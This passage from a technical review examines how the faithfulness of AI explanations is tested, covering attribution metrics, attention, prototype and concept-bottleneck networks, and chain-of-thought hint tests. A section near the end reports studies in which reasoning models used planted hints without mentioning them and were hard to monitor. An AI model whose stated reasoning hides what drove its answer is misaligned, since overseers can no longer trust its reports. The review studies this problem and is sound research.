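| a, b, c | 1.0, 0.4, 0 | 0.47 | 0.6, 0.6, 1.0 | 0.73 |
| a, c, b | 1.0, 0.6, 0 | 0.53 | 0.6, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.87 |

The order that scores best on insertion scores worst on deletion. The curves also depend only on how a map orders the features. Both maps of this applicant rank the account first and the other two features equal, so they get the same areas under the curves, even though one gives the salary 0.3 and the other gives it 0.

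In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) trained a network to produce maps with a large insertion area. They reason that if the area measures what people want from a map, a method should maximise it directly. They also prove that the best ranking contains the best set of features at every size, provided that each of these sets contains the next smaller one. Deletion in the lending model breaks that condition. The best single feature to remove is the account, which leaves a score of 0.6, but the best pair is the salary and the guarantor, which leaves 0.4. A ranking that starts with the account therefore cannot have the best pair as its first two features.

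A high score on a metric is also weaker evidence when the method was trained on that metric. Cai and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the removal order that changes the output most can differ from one that reflects how the model behaves. Because Møller and colleagues' method was built to achieve a high insertion area, their other tests matter more. For example, their maps also did well on stability under small changes to the input.

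### Infidelity and faithfulness correlation

Two further measures use the map's numbers as well as their order. Infidelity, from Yeh and colleagues, treats the map φ as a prediction of how much the score will fall when the input changes by an amount I:

infidelity = average of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

Here φ·I multiplies each feature's importance by the change in that feature and adds up the results. Lower is better. Faithfulness correlation, from Bhatt and colleagues, removes random groups of n features. It then calculates the correlation, over those groups, between the fall in the score and the summed importance of the group:

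faithfulness correlation = corr(s(x) − s(x without S), Σ φ_j for j in S)

Both formulas leave a setting open, and in the lending model the setting decides the result.

| Test | Map (0, 0, 0.4) | Map (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Infidelity, removing one feature at a time | 0 | 0.06 |
| Infidelity, removing two at a time | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Faithfulness correlation, n = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Faithfulness correlation, n = 2 | −1 | −1 |

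The occlusion map gets the better infidelity score if the test removes single features, and the Integrated Gradients map does if it removes pairs. For both maps, the correlation goes from 1 with single features to −1 with pairs, because the pair with the lowest total importance, the salary and the guarantor, causes the largest fall. Such extreme values are easy to get with only three groups to correlate, and a real network with thousands of features would give less extreme ones. But the reversal comes from features that can substitute for each other, which are common in images and text.

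*Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes another check: whether a map's numbers add up to the difference between the input's score and the baseline's. The Integrated Gradients map passes, but the occlusion map fails because its numbers add up to 0.4 and the difference is 1.0. Methods designed to meet this condition pass automatically, so the check is of little use for ranking them.

### Eight criteria in a common form

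*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines this kind of conflict precisely. Two criteria are "rank-non-equivalent" if, for some model score and some input, they rank some pair of explanations in strictly opposite orders. The sets {a} and {c} are such a pair for comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness all conflict with one another, using a model with four yes/no features and three maps of one input. The maps score 0, 25.5 and 28 on infidelity, where lower is better, so the first map is best. They score 19, 13 and 14 on sufficiency, where lower is also better, so the second is best. They score 14, 15 and 19 on comprehensiveness, where higher is better, so the third is best. The conflict does not depend on strange behaviour by the model,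 because switching on a feature never lowers its score.

They then rewrite eight published criteria in one form with three components: the set of altered inputs to compare with the original, an assessment rule specifying which model responses count in the explanation's favour, and a way of aggregating the assessments into one number.

| Criterion | Altered inputs | Response that counts in the explanation's favour | Aggregation |
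|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | random changes | the fall in score is close to the map's prediction | mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | random groups of fixed size removed | larger falls for groups with more importance | correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | named features removed | a large fall | one comparison |
| AOPC | top-ranked features replaced, at several sizes | a large fall | mean |
| Prediction gap on important features (PGI) | top-ranked features perturbed, at several sizes | a large change, up or down | mean |
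| Sufficiency | only the named features kept | a small fall | one comparison |
| Insertion area | top-ranked features restored, at several sizes | a high score | mean |
| Prediction gap on unimportant features (PGU) | all but the top-ranked features perturbed, at several sizes | little change, up or down | mean |

The rewriting doesn't change how each criterion ranks explanations, and it makes some relationships between criteria easy to see. For example, comprehensiveness and AOPC use the same assessment rule and differ only in the inputs they compare.

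From this, Shanklin and colleagues argue that the criteria are not noisy measurements of a single quantity. "Faithful" means accurate about the model, but a set of features is not by itself a definite claim, so it cannot be accurate or inaccurate. For example, naming the salary might mean that the score depends on it, which is false for this applicant, or that a salary is enough for approval, which is true. They conclude that developers and auditors should choose the criterion that matches the claim, and that the claim depends on the explanation's purpose, such as giving a rejected borrower a legally required notice.

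The argument fits the lending example, where every disagreement disappears once someone states the claim. But one reversed pair is enough to satisfy the definition, so the proof doesn't show how often the criteria disagree about maps of real networks. Tests on images also show that some disagreement comes from faulty measurement.

### Inputs that the network has never seen

Photographs have no natural value that stands for a missing patch, whereas a loan application with the salary removed still describes a possible applicant. If a researcher blacks out a patch, the network receives a picture unlike anything in its training data, and its score may fall because of the black square rather than what the square hides. Møller and colleagues follow the usual convention of setting pixels to zero for deletion and blurring them for insertion.

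In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) measured how much the replacement matters. They tested a network that sorts breast MRI scans into malignant, benign and no lesion, using 116 scans. They compared several ways of replacing patches, including attention masking, which avoids inserting anything artificial by making the network skip the patch. The table gives the deletion areas, where lower is better, for three of their methods and for a random order of removal.

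| Replacement | Random order | Grad-CAM | Gradient Attention Rollout | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 | 0.358 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 | 0.383 |
| Darkest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 | 0.388 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

Grad-CAM and HiResCAM combine gradients with the activity of a layer inside the network, and Gradient Attention Rollout combines gradients with attention weights across layers. All three are clearly better than chance with attention masking, but only about as good as chance with black patches, where HiResCAM looks slightly worse. The order of the two leading methods also changes with the replacement, although the gaps between them are smaller than the measurement uncertainty. The network was right about only 57% of the scans, so the ranking may not hold for more accurate networks. The test's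 dependence on the replacement is a problem for any network, however, because the same map can score no better than a random order under one replacement and clearly better under another.

The same study found a second source of unfairness. Part of Grad-CAM's lead came from using maps specific to each class, while a plain attention map is the same for every class. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes, its deletion area under attention masking rose from 0.336 to 0.475, worse than the 0.407 for the last layer's attention.

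Localisation scores measure how well a map covers the object in the picture, without altering the input. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) reports them as a complement to deletion and insertion, because a network may rely on the background, in which case a faithful map would highlight the background and score poorly. The same paper leaves out average drop and average increase, two formerly popular measures, after other researchers found a flaw in both.

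### Removing features and retraining

In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed remove and retrain (ROAR) to address the problem of unnatural inputs. The researcher makes a map for every image in the dataset, removes the highest-scoring pixels from each image, and trains a new network of the same design on the altered images. Because the new network is trained on images with gaps, the gaps should no longer disrupt its predictions. If its accuracy is much lower than the original network's, the maps had marked pixels that mattered. Hooker and colleagues reported that many popular methods did no better than choosing pixels at random.

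ROAR is still in use. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) applied it to CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. When the half of the pixels that its maps ranked highest were removed, the retrained network's accuracy was about 30%, significantly lower than with the competing methods.

After retraining, the test no longer examines the network that the map explains. Suppose that nearly every applicant in a bank's records who has a salary also has a guarantor, and that a network uses only the salary. A correct map marks the salary. But a network retrained without salary data can use the guarantor instead and be almost as accurate, so ROAR would score the correct map poorly.

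Cai and colleagues identified a subtler fault, which they call the sign issue. Many methods give a feature a negative score if it is stronger evidence for some other class. Suppose wheels are stronger evidence for "truck" than for "car". ROAR removes the wheels from images of trucks, where they score high, but may leave them in images of cars, where they can score negative. In the altered dataset wheels then appear only on cars, so the retrained network can recognise a car by its wheels more easily than before. Accuracy remains high, which makes the maps look useless even though they were right about the original network.

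To test this, Cai and colleagues applied three gradient methods to networks for three image datasets and removed 90% of the pixels. Under ROAR, all three methods did worse than random removal, and their ranking changed between datasets. The team then reversed the procedure, keeping the highest-scoring pixels and removing the rest, so a good map should preserve accuracy. Integrated Gradients came first on all three datasets in this version. Retraining only the network's final layer, on a tenth of the data for a tenth of the usual training time, is about 100 times faster than full retraining.

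The new test ranks Integrated Gradients first, as theory predicts, and Cai and colleagues count this in the test's favour. Their reasoning is partly circular, because people want such tests to find out whether the theory holds for actual networks. Their own larger experiment gives reason to doubt that it always does, since Integrated Gradients did no better than random on Swin Transformer, a more recent type of image network.

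### Randomising the network

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues introduced tests they called sanity checks. In one, they replace the network's learned parameters with random numbers and make the map again. If the map looks much the same, it cannot have depended on what the network learned. In another, they train a network on shuffled labels, which removes any real connection between pictures and classes, and compare its maps with those of a properly trained network. Poolpol and colleagues summarise the results as showing that salience methods can be insensitive to both parameters and labels.

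People can miss it when a salience map doesn't mark what the network uses. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) notes that the maps of several salience methods resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines the shapes in a picture without using the network. The outline of a dog looks like a plausible explanation for the answer "dog" whatever the network did.

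These checks can only rule methods out. A map that displayed arbitrary parameters would change completely when the parameters changed, so it would pass without explaining anything. The checks also don't rank the methods that pass, so researchers still need metrics for that.

### How reliable the metrics are

Tomsett and colleagues applied sanity checks to the metrics themselves. They trained one network to 86% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and made maps with four salience methods and an edge detector. They scored the maps with AOPC, removing either the most or the least important pixels first, and with the correlation between each pixel's importance and the effect of changing that pixel alone. They tried replacing pixels with the average pixel value and with random colours.

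Their statistics come from psychological testing, where researchers check whether different raters agree. Here each image acts as a rater that ranks the salience methods. Krippendorff's alpha measures the agreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means that every image gives the same ranking, and 0 means that the rankings look random. Tomsett and colleagues found that the metrics can be statistically unreliable on individual maps, so a method's average score over a dataset may be a poor guide to which method is best for the next image. They also checked whether the methods tended to score well on the same images, and whether different metrics agreed about the same method's maps. They concluded that the metrics were not measuring the same notion of fidelity, and that details of a metric's calculation can change its results significantly. *Classification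 Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) points out that a metric must give consistent results to measure the right thing, though consistency does not prove that it does.

The study covered only one small network, and other work is more encouraging. According to *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), Chan and colleagues compared comprehensiveness and sufficiency with four other measures in 2022 and found that these two rate more faithful explanations as better. Shanklin and colleagues add that the comparison counted how often each metric rated faithful explanations above random ones. That is a fairly easy test, because a metric can reliably rate random maps as worse and still fail to show which of two reasonable maps is better, which is what a user normally needs to know.

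*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger comparison. It covered 17 salience methods, 20 metrics and nine datasets of images, 3D scans and point clouds (sets of points that outline a solid object). With three networks for each dataset, this came to 7,560 combinations, about 327,000 maps and 378,000 scores. Eleven metrics were meant to measure faithfulness, six measured stability under small changes, and three measured how simple a map is.

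For each method, the team tested whether different metrics gave it more similar ranks than chance would. On images, the metrics largely agreed about three of the methods. For four others, including occlusion, they agreed better than chance in only about 27% of cases. Attention-based methods had some of the widest spreads. LRP attention, which traces relevance back through a network's attention layers, ranked first of 17 on three of the eleven faithfulness metrics for images, 16th on two others and last on another. Its average rank was 7.5, which would make it look like a middling method. Klein and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the spread of the ranks along with the average.

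Their rankings did usually carry over from one dataset or network design to another if the type of input stayed the same. Expected Gradients, a relative of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baselines, was consistently among the best for faithfulness and stability. The simplicity metrics treat every pixel separately, so they give scattered dots a better score than one compact region, though most people would find the region simpler.

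Tests in 2026 gave mixed results. Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026), in *DocXEval*, compared 13 methods on four networks that read scanned documents, using 17 metrics and eight datasets. AOPC, sufficiency and faithfulness correlation ranked the methods in similar orders. A version of infidelity and the monotonicity metric did not correlate with any other faithfulness metric, and the team judged both unreliable. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) similarly found that the rankings from its new metric had a correlation of 0.63 with those from faithfulness correlation but only 0.12 with those from infidelity. Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, tried eight metrics on maps of what makes a network uncertain. Most of these metrics ranked the methods consistently across samples, unlike those in Tomsett's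 study, but scores for different methods were still not correlated.

Metrics may agree only because they remove features in similar ways, as comprehensiveness and AOPC do. Infidelity's disagreement with the other metrics does not by itself show that it is wrong, since it tests a different claim. The large comparisons also disagree about which method is best. Saifullah and colleagues rated occlusion the best overall, but in Klein's study its median rank for faithfulness on images was 10th of 17. Documents and photographs are different enough that both results could be right.

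### What the toolkits standardise

Several software packages now calculate these metrics, and Quantus is the broadest. Schiller and colleagues credit it with over 30 metrics and cite a survey in which it covered six of twelve desirable properties of explanations, the most of any toolkit compared. Pereira and colleagues counted 27 metrics in it, nine of them for faithfulness. By their count, Captum and AIX360, which are also well known, had two each, because they are mainly meant to produce explanations, not score them.

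OpenXAI, which Agarwal and colleagues released in 2022, is the source of the two prediction gaps in Shanklin's list. For the k highest-ranked features, the gap on important features is

PGI = average of |s(x) − s(x′)|

where x′ is the input with random noise added to those features. PGU uses the same formula with noise added to all the other features. Researchers calculate both for a range of k and report the area under the curve. Noise avoids the jump to black or zero, but someone still has to decide how much of it to add.

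A shared formula therefore leaves many decisions to the user. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* uses 50 random changes of a fixed size for infidelity, and 50 random groups containing 30% of the features for faithfulness correlation, with the training average as the replacement. In the lending model, changing only the size of the groups can reverse a result. Saifullah and colleagues had to choose separate replacements for words, positions and images. Because occlusion works on whole words and patches while gradient methods score every number in the input, they also had to add up scores over each word or patch. Otherwise the finer maps would have looked more complicated. To use a Quantus metric designed for images on rows of a table, Pereira and colleagues reshaped each row as if its columns were pixels.

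The toolkits also leave researchers to choose among the metrics, so two papers can both report Quantus scores for faithfulness with no metric in common. The toolkits do not cover every kind of explanation either. Quantus works with any method that produces an array of importance scores, one for each feature. A decision tree or a written reason would first have to be converted into such an array, which would discard the tree's conditions and most of the written reason's meaning. Klein and colleagues likewise left symbolic explanations out of their comparison.

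## Testing networks that explain themselves

Researchers apply salience methods to a network that is already trained, while a self-explaining network produces explanations as part of its normal operation. Someone still has to check those explanations, which now come from the same system as the answers.

### Four designs and the claims behind them

An attention network gives each part of its input a weight. A prototype network compares patches of a new image with stored patches from training images, and adds up the similarities to choose a class. A concept bottleneck network first scores a list of named concepts, such as "black wings", then computes the answer from those scores alone. Other networks generate a reason in words, either after the answer or, in reasoning language models, before it.

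| Design | What the user sees | The claim that comes with it |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | weights on words or patches | the answer depended most on the parts with high weights |
| Prototypes | pairs of matching patches | the image got its class because it looks like these examples |
| Concept bottleneck | scores for named concepts | the answer depends on these concepts and nothing else |
| Generated reason | a sentence or a longer text | the stated reason led to the answer |

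### The form proposed by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, gave a general definition of a self-explaining network. Its output has the form

f(x) = g(θ₁(x)·h₁(x), …, θₖ(x)·hₖ(x))

Each h is a concept, which can be a raw feature or something the network has learned, and each θ is the weight of that concept for this input. The function g combines the products, usually by adding them. The explanation is the list of concepts and weights.

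The definition also requires the function g to keep the contributions separate and never lower the output when a contribution grows. The concepts must be few, people must be able to understand each one, and the weights must change only slowly as the concepts change. The lending model fits this form if h₁ is "has a salary or a guarantor" and h₂ is "has an account", with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 for every applicant.

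When a neural network calculates the weights, they can change quickly as the input changes, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola add a penalty during training. The penalty measures the difference between the true slope of the output and the slope it would have if the weights were constants. On handwritten digits, accuracy fell slightly, from 99.11% without the penalty to 98.7% at the strongest setting they used.

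They proposed three desiderata for explanations and tested each one differently:

- **Explicitness** is whether people can understand the explanation immediately. They judged this by looking at examples. One learned concept seemed to stand for diagonal strokes, which are common in sevens.
- **Faithfulness** is whether the weights indicate true importance. They set one θ at a time to zero, recorded how far the probability of the predicted class fell, and correlated the falls with the weights.
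- **Stability** is whether similar inputs get similar explanations. They searched near each input x for the x′ that maximises ‖θ(x) − θ(x′)‖ ÷ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖, where a low maximum is good.

Their networks were consistently more stable than LIME and the salience methods they were compared with. In one example, slight noise changed the predicted probability for a digit by at most 0.0001, but the explanations from the other methods changed considerably. However, the stability formula measures changes in the weights relative to changes in the concepts, so it does not penalise unstable concepts. *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models* (2019) exploited this gap with altered inputs that left the output the same but changed the explanation significantly. The weakness was in the first stage, which turns the input into concepts.

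### Bad reasoning or bad reporting

Gilpin and colleagues pointed out that any evaluation of a self-explaining system tests the system and its explanation together. If an explanation looks odd, the fault may be in the network's reasoning or only in the explanation. A sensible explanation can also hide bad reasoning.

Suppose one lending network approves anyone with a salary or a guarantor, while a second, faulty network approves anyone with an account. Both approve an applicant who has a salary and an account but no guarantor, and each then generates a reason.

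| | Accurate report | Inaccurate report |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound reasoning** (salary or guarantor) | "because of the salary": sensible | "because of the account": odd |
| **Faulty reasoning** (account) | "because of the account": odd | "because of the salary": sensible |

Each sentence appears in two cells, so a reader who sees only the sentence cannot tell which network produced it. Dembinsky and colleagues draw a similar diagram for heatmaps. They mark only one of the four cases, a correct model with a correct explanation, as one where people who judge by appearance reach the right conclusion.

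Many common tests measure only how sensible an explanation looks. Researchers compare a network's attention with where people look, compare generated sentences with sentences that people wrote, or ask users how reasonable an explanation seems. These tests separate sensible-looking explanations from odd ones, but each time they leave two cells mixed together. Measuring accuracy on this applicant would not help either, since both networks approve the application.

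Changing the input separates the cases. If the tester removes the salary and keeps the account, the sound network declines and the faulty one still approves. If the tester removes the account instead, the sound network approves and the faulty one declines. These two trials identify the row without using the explanation, and comparing the sentence with the result identifies the column. Researchers can also train a network to have a known fault, so they know the row in advance.

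### The dispute over attention

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested attention in networks that read text in both directions before weighting the words. They reasoned that if the weights explain the output, the weights should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and changing the weights should change the output.

The first test used Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. On film reviews from IMDb, the average τ was 0.37 between attention and gradients, and about 0.30 between attention and the effect of leaving out each word. Agreement was much weaker on newsgroup posts, where τ between attention and gradients was 0.08 for one class and 0.13 for the other.

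For the second test, they changed the attention weights and kept the rest of the network fixed. In one negative review, the original attention was concentrated on "waste", but they found other weights that favoured "was" and left the output at 0.01. Shuffling the weights at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006. They argued that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the same prediction.

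One likely cause is that the network mixes information between words before it applies attention, so the weight on "was" may let through information about "waste". Jain and Wallace's own comparison fits this account, since τ with gradients on IMDb rose to about 0.65 in a simpler network that processes each word separately.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlations convincing but objected to the second test because the substitute weights did not come from any trained network. Jain and Wallace had searched for them separately for each review, and an average review has 179 words, which left a great deal of freedom in choosing the weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also held that attention can be one valid explanation without being the only one.

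They first checked whether the networks needed attention. When every word had equal weight, the F1 score (which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms) fell from 0.964 to 0.960 on one news dataset. They dropped that dataset and another like it, because attention cannot explain much in a network that does equally well without it. They then trained complete adversary networks to give nearly the same outputs as the originals but with very different attention. Finally, they gave several sets of attention weights to a simple network that sees each word on its own, and measured its F1 score.

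| Weights given to the simple network | Diabetes records | Anaemia records | Film sentences | IMDb reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were more useful than the adversary's on three of the four datasets, so they were not arbitrary. On the anaemia records, though, the adversary's weights did just as well. The test measures whether the weights help a different network, which doesn't show that the first network depended on them. The two papers are compatible if we read them as answering different questions. Attention often contains information about which words matter, but a high weight doesn't prove that the network relied on that word.

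Later work supports this caution. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) describes a training method that lowers the attention on chosen words even though the model demonstrably relies on them. Current language models have many attention calculations, called heads, in every layer. According to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), when earlier experiments removed heads one at a time, those with the highest average weights were not necessarily the most important, and some with lower weights were essential for handling rare words. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) tests such models more directly by shifting 16–24% of the attention, confirming the shift, and then checking whether the model's behaviour changes in the predicted direction.

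### Whether prototypes look alike for the reason people think

*This Looks Like That* (2018) introduced ProtoPNet, the best-known prototype network. The paper argues that explanations based on prototypes added to a finished network are not always faithful, because those prototypes take no part in the network's calculations. ProtoPNet, by contrast, classifies images using its prototypes. The paper's examples are appealing. The image patches closest to one prototype were all heads of black-footed albatrosses, and those closest to another were yellow stripes on the wings of golden-winged warblers.

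The network compares its internal representations of the patches, while a person compares the pictures, and the two comparisons can give very different results. In the lending network, for example, the internal unit outputs 1 for anyone with a salary or a guarantor, so it doesn't distinguish an applicant who has only a salary from one who has only a guarantor.

| Pair of applicants | Features that differ | Difference in the internal unit |
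|---|---|---|
| only a salary; only a guarantor | 2 of 3 | 0 |
| only a salary; nothing | 1 of 3 | 1 |

A prototype explanation could accurately match the first pair, since the network treats them as identical, but a customer who looked for a shared feature would not find one.

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested ProtoPNet for this gap with two experiments in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*. One added noise crafted to mislead the similarity scores, and the other used the artefacts left by JPEG compression. Both could make the explanations misleading and the decisions incoherent. The compression result is more worrying in practice because compression artefacts occur without an attacker. If a network matches two patches partly because of how someone saved the files, a person shown the patches will probably attribute the match to the beak or the feathers. The albatross heads are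 therefore weak evidence, because they show that the patches share something a person can name but not whether the network used it. A better test would alter one property at a time, such as colour or compression, and record the change in the similarity score.

### Leakage through concept scores

A concept bottleneck is supposed to pass on only the named concepts. But most of these networks pass on a probability for each concept, which can contain more information than a yes or no. Researchers call the extra information leakage.

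Suppose a lending network has a bottleneck with only one concept, "has a salary", and produces these scores:

| Salary | Guarantor | Score for "has a salary" | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.0 | decline |
| no | yes | 0.2 | approve |
| yes | no | 0.8 | approve |
| yes | yes | 1.0 | approve |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the score correctly identifies who has a salary. The final step approves any score above 0.1, so every decision also matches the original model. Concept accuracy and decision accuracy are both perfect, but the salary score also carries information about the guarantor. If a clerk confirms that the second applicant has no salary by setting the score to exactly 0, the network changes its decision to a refusal.

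Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, demonstrated leakage with concepts that should have been useless. They took images of handwritten digits, removed all the fours and fives, and trained a network to score two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". The true answer to both was always no. They then froze that network and trained a second one to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two scores. Guessing would give 50%, but the second network reached 69%. The first network had never been trained on the odd-or-even task, so it had not learned to encode the answer in its scores. The scores varied with how much each digit resembled a four or a five, and this variation helped the second network tell odd from even.

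Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure leakage with the concepts-task leakage score (CTL). For one concept it is

CTL = max(0, I(ĉ, y)/H(y) − I(c, y)/H(y))

Here y is the answer, c is the true concept and ĉ is the network's score for it. H(y) is the uncertainty about the answer, and I is how much of that uncertainty knowing the concept removes. If the four kinds of applicant in the table are equally common, knowing the true salary removes 38% of the uncertainty about the decision. Knowing the network's score removes all of it, so CTL is 0.62.

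They also tested what happens when a person replaces every concept score with the true value, which should do no harm in a well-behaved network. They compared two networks that classify images of simple 3D shapes, one trained with ten times as much emphasis on getting the concepts right as the other. Both had concept and task accuracies of 1.000. After the replacement, the network with more emphasis on concepts lost nothing relative to a final step trained on true concepts, while the other lost 0.674. Across eight dataset settings, the correlation between CTL and this loss ranged from 0.49 to 0.84, so CTL is a useful warning but an imperfect predictor.

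*CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) compared six designs on three image datasets. "Hard" networks, which pass on only a yes or no for each concept, leaked almost nothing, and "soft" ones leaked more. The difference was large on PartImageNet, which has only 40 concepts for 158 classes. A classifier given the true yes/no concepts was right about 12% of the time, compared with 9–10% for the hard networks and 71–75% for the soft ones. Most of the soft networks' accuracy must therefore come from information that the concept labels do not contain, although their concept accuracy was 98–99%. Leakage scores averaged over single concepts can understate the total leakage, because small leaks in 40 concepts add up.

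The same study tested whether the networks used the right part of the image for each concept. On bird photographs, between 26% and 40% of the positive importance in Grad-CAM salience maps fell within the annotated part, depending on the design. Guided Grad-CAM, a finer-grained version, gave 53–68%. On a dataset with small parts, all designs scored below 10% with either method. These low scores suggest that the networks used the wrong regions for small parts, but some of the error may come from the maps.

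A low leakage score can also mislead. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a CTL of 0.0017 for one design, compared with 0.0523 for an ordinary concept bottleneck. The score is near zero because this design predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a different check, retraining the network after shuffling the concept labels between images. The shuffled labels contain no information about the images, so accuracy well above chance means the answer is getting through some other way.

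Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that some leakage is necessary for accuracy because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. If nobody labelled "scales", for example, a strict bottleneck will struggle to recognise reptiles. Leakage need not spoil corrections by users if the network also trains on cases where all the concept values are correct. This argument is persuasive for a doctor who wants an accurate tool that responds to corrections, but it helps an auditor much less, since the list of concepts would still leave out part of the reason for a prediction. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that with an incomplete list even a network without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions. That is true of the task, but the list in such a network at least contains everything that reached the final step.

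### Changing the question and reading the stated reason

A reasoning language model writes out a chain of thought before its answer. This text becomes part of the input for the words that follow, so it can affect the answer, unlike an explanation written afterwards. *Lie to Me* (2026), a study of reasoning models, describes earlier tests that altered the chain by cutting it short, inserting mistakes or paraphrasing it. If the answer stays the same when most of the reasoning is removed, it probably did not depend on that reasoning.

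Another test alters the question. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), the model first answers a multiple-choice question normally, then answers it again with a line added at the start saying that a Stanford professor favours a different, randomly chosen option. The researchers keep only the cases where the model switches to the professor's option, and check whether its stated reasoning reflects the hint. If the model switches on 40 of 200 questions and its reasoning mentions the hint in 10 of those 40, the score is 25%.

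Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic ran a larger test of this type in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They used six kinds of hint, including a professor's opinion and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are old by late-2026 standards, so the percentages may not apply to current ones. *Lie to Me* also cites a study in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than their non-reasoning counterparts, but that study used only hints about someone's opinion, on a single set of questions. Rates from different models and hints are therefore hard to compare.

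*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Any short text leaves out most of what influenced an answer, so an omission may only make the explanation incomplete. Searching for the hint's words can also make an unfaithful explanation look faithful, because a model can mention a hint that had no influence on its reasoning. These are good reasons not to treat 25% as the share of honest explanations. The omission still matters to someone who reads the chain of thought to find out whether a model is relying on something it shouldn't. *Lie to Me* cites work that treats how well a reader can detect this as a property separate from faithfulness, called monitorability, and reports that models can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor because they omit key factors.

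### "Approved because of a" when a and b both hold

Suppose the lending network approves an applicant who has both a salary (a) and a guarantor (b), and outputs "approved because the applicant has a regular salary". We know the network fully, so we can try each test on this sentence.

| Change | Decision before and after | Result for the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only the salary | approve, approve | supported: the salary is enough |
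| Remove only the salary | approve, approve | not supported: the salary made no difference |
| Add a salary for someone with only a guarantor | approve, approve | no result: the hint test leaves out cases without a switch |
| Add a salary for someone with neither | decline, approve | supported: the salary changed the decision |

The salary is enough for the decision, but removing it changes nothing, so whether the explanation is good depends on what "because" means, as it did for sets of named features. The sentence "because the applicant has a guarantor" would do equally well on the first two tests. The reason that matches the rule is "because the applicant has a salary or a guarantor, and either is enough".

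The hint test never covers cases with two sufficient reasons, because adding the second doesn't change the answer. Language models often face such cases, for example when they have both a remembered fact and a clue in the question, so a high score on the hint test is weak evidence about them. A tester can learn more by removing the salary and reading the network's new explanation. The decision should still be approval, but the explanation should now cite the guarantor. If it still cites the salary, it is wrong.

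### Whether built-in explanations are faithful by construction

Supporters of self-explaining networks can make a strong case that most of these tests are unnecessary. In a network of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's form that adds up its contributions, the explanation contains every number that enters the final step, and adding them up gives exactly the network's score. The explanation doesn't rely on a proxy that might disagree with the network, and a tester can remove a concept cleanly by setting its weight to zero, without blacking out part of a photograph. *Progressive Localisation in Localist LLMs* (2025) makes the same kind of claim about attention shaped by a training penalty, arguing that the weights are the actual mechanism, with no gap between it and the explanation.

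This argument is right about the final step, but it proves less about the rest of the network than it seems to. A lending network could use the three raw features as its concepts and reproduce the lending model's scores perfectly. For an applicant with all three, it gives the salary and the guarantor weights of 0.3 each and the account 0.4. For an applicant without a salary, it gives the guarantor 0.6 and the account 0.4. Setting the salary's weight to zero for the first applicant lowers the score by 0.3, as the explanation predicts. Removing the salary from the application doesn't lower the score, because the network raises the guarantor's weight to 0.6. The explanation would still pass the faithfulness test from 2018, because the test changes a weight after the network has processed the whole application.

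The stability penalty would discourage these weights, because the true slopes for this applicant are 0, 0 and 0.4. But those slopes add up to 0.4 and the score is 1.0, so no three weights can match both the slopes and the score. A constant term of 0.6 would fix the sum but leave most of the score unexplained. The earlier version, with "has a salary or a guarantor" as a single concept, avoids these problems. Both versions have the same general form, so the form alone cannot guarantee a faithful explanation.

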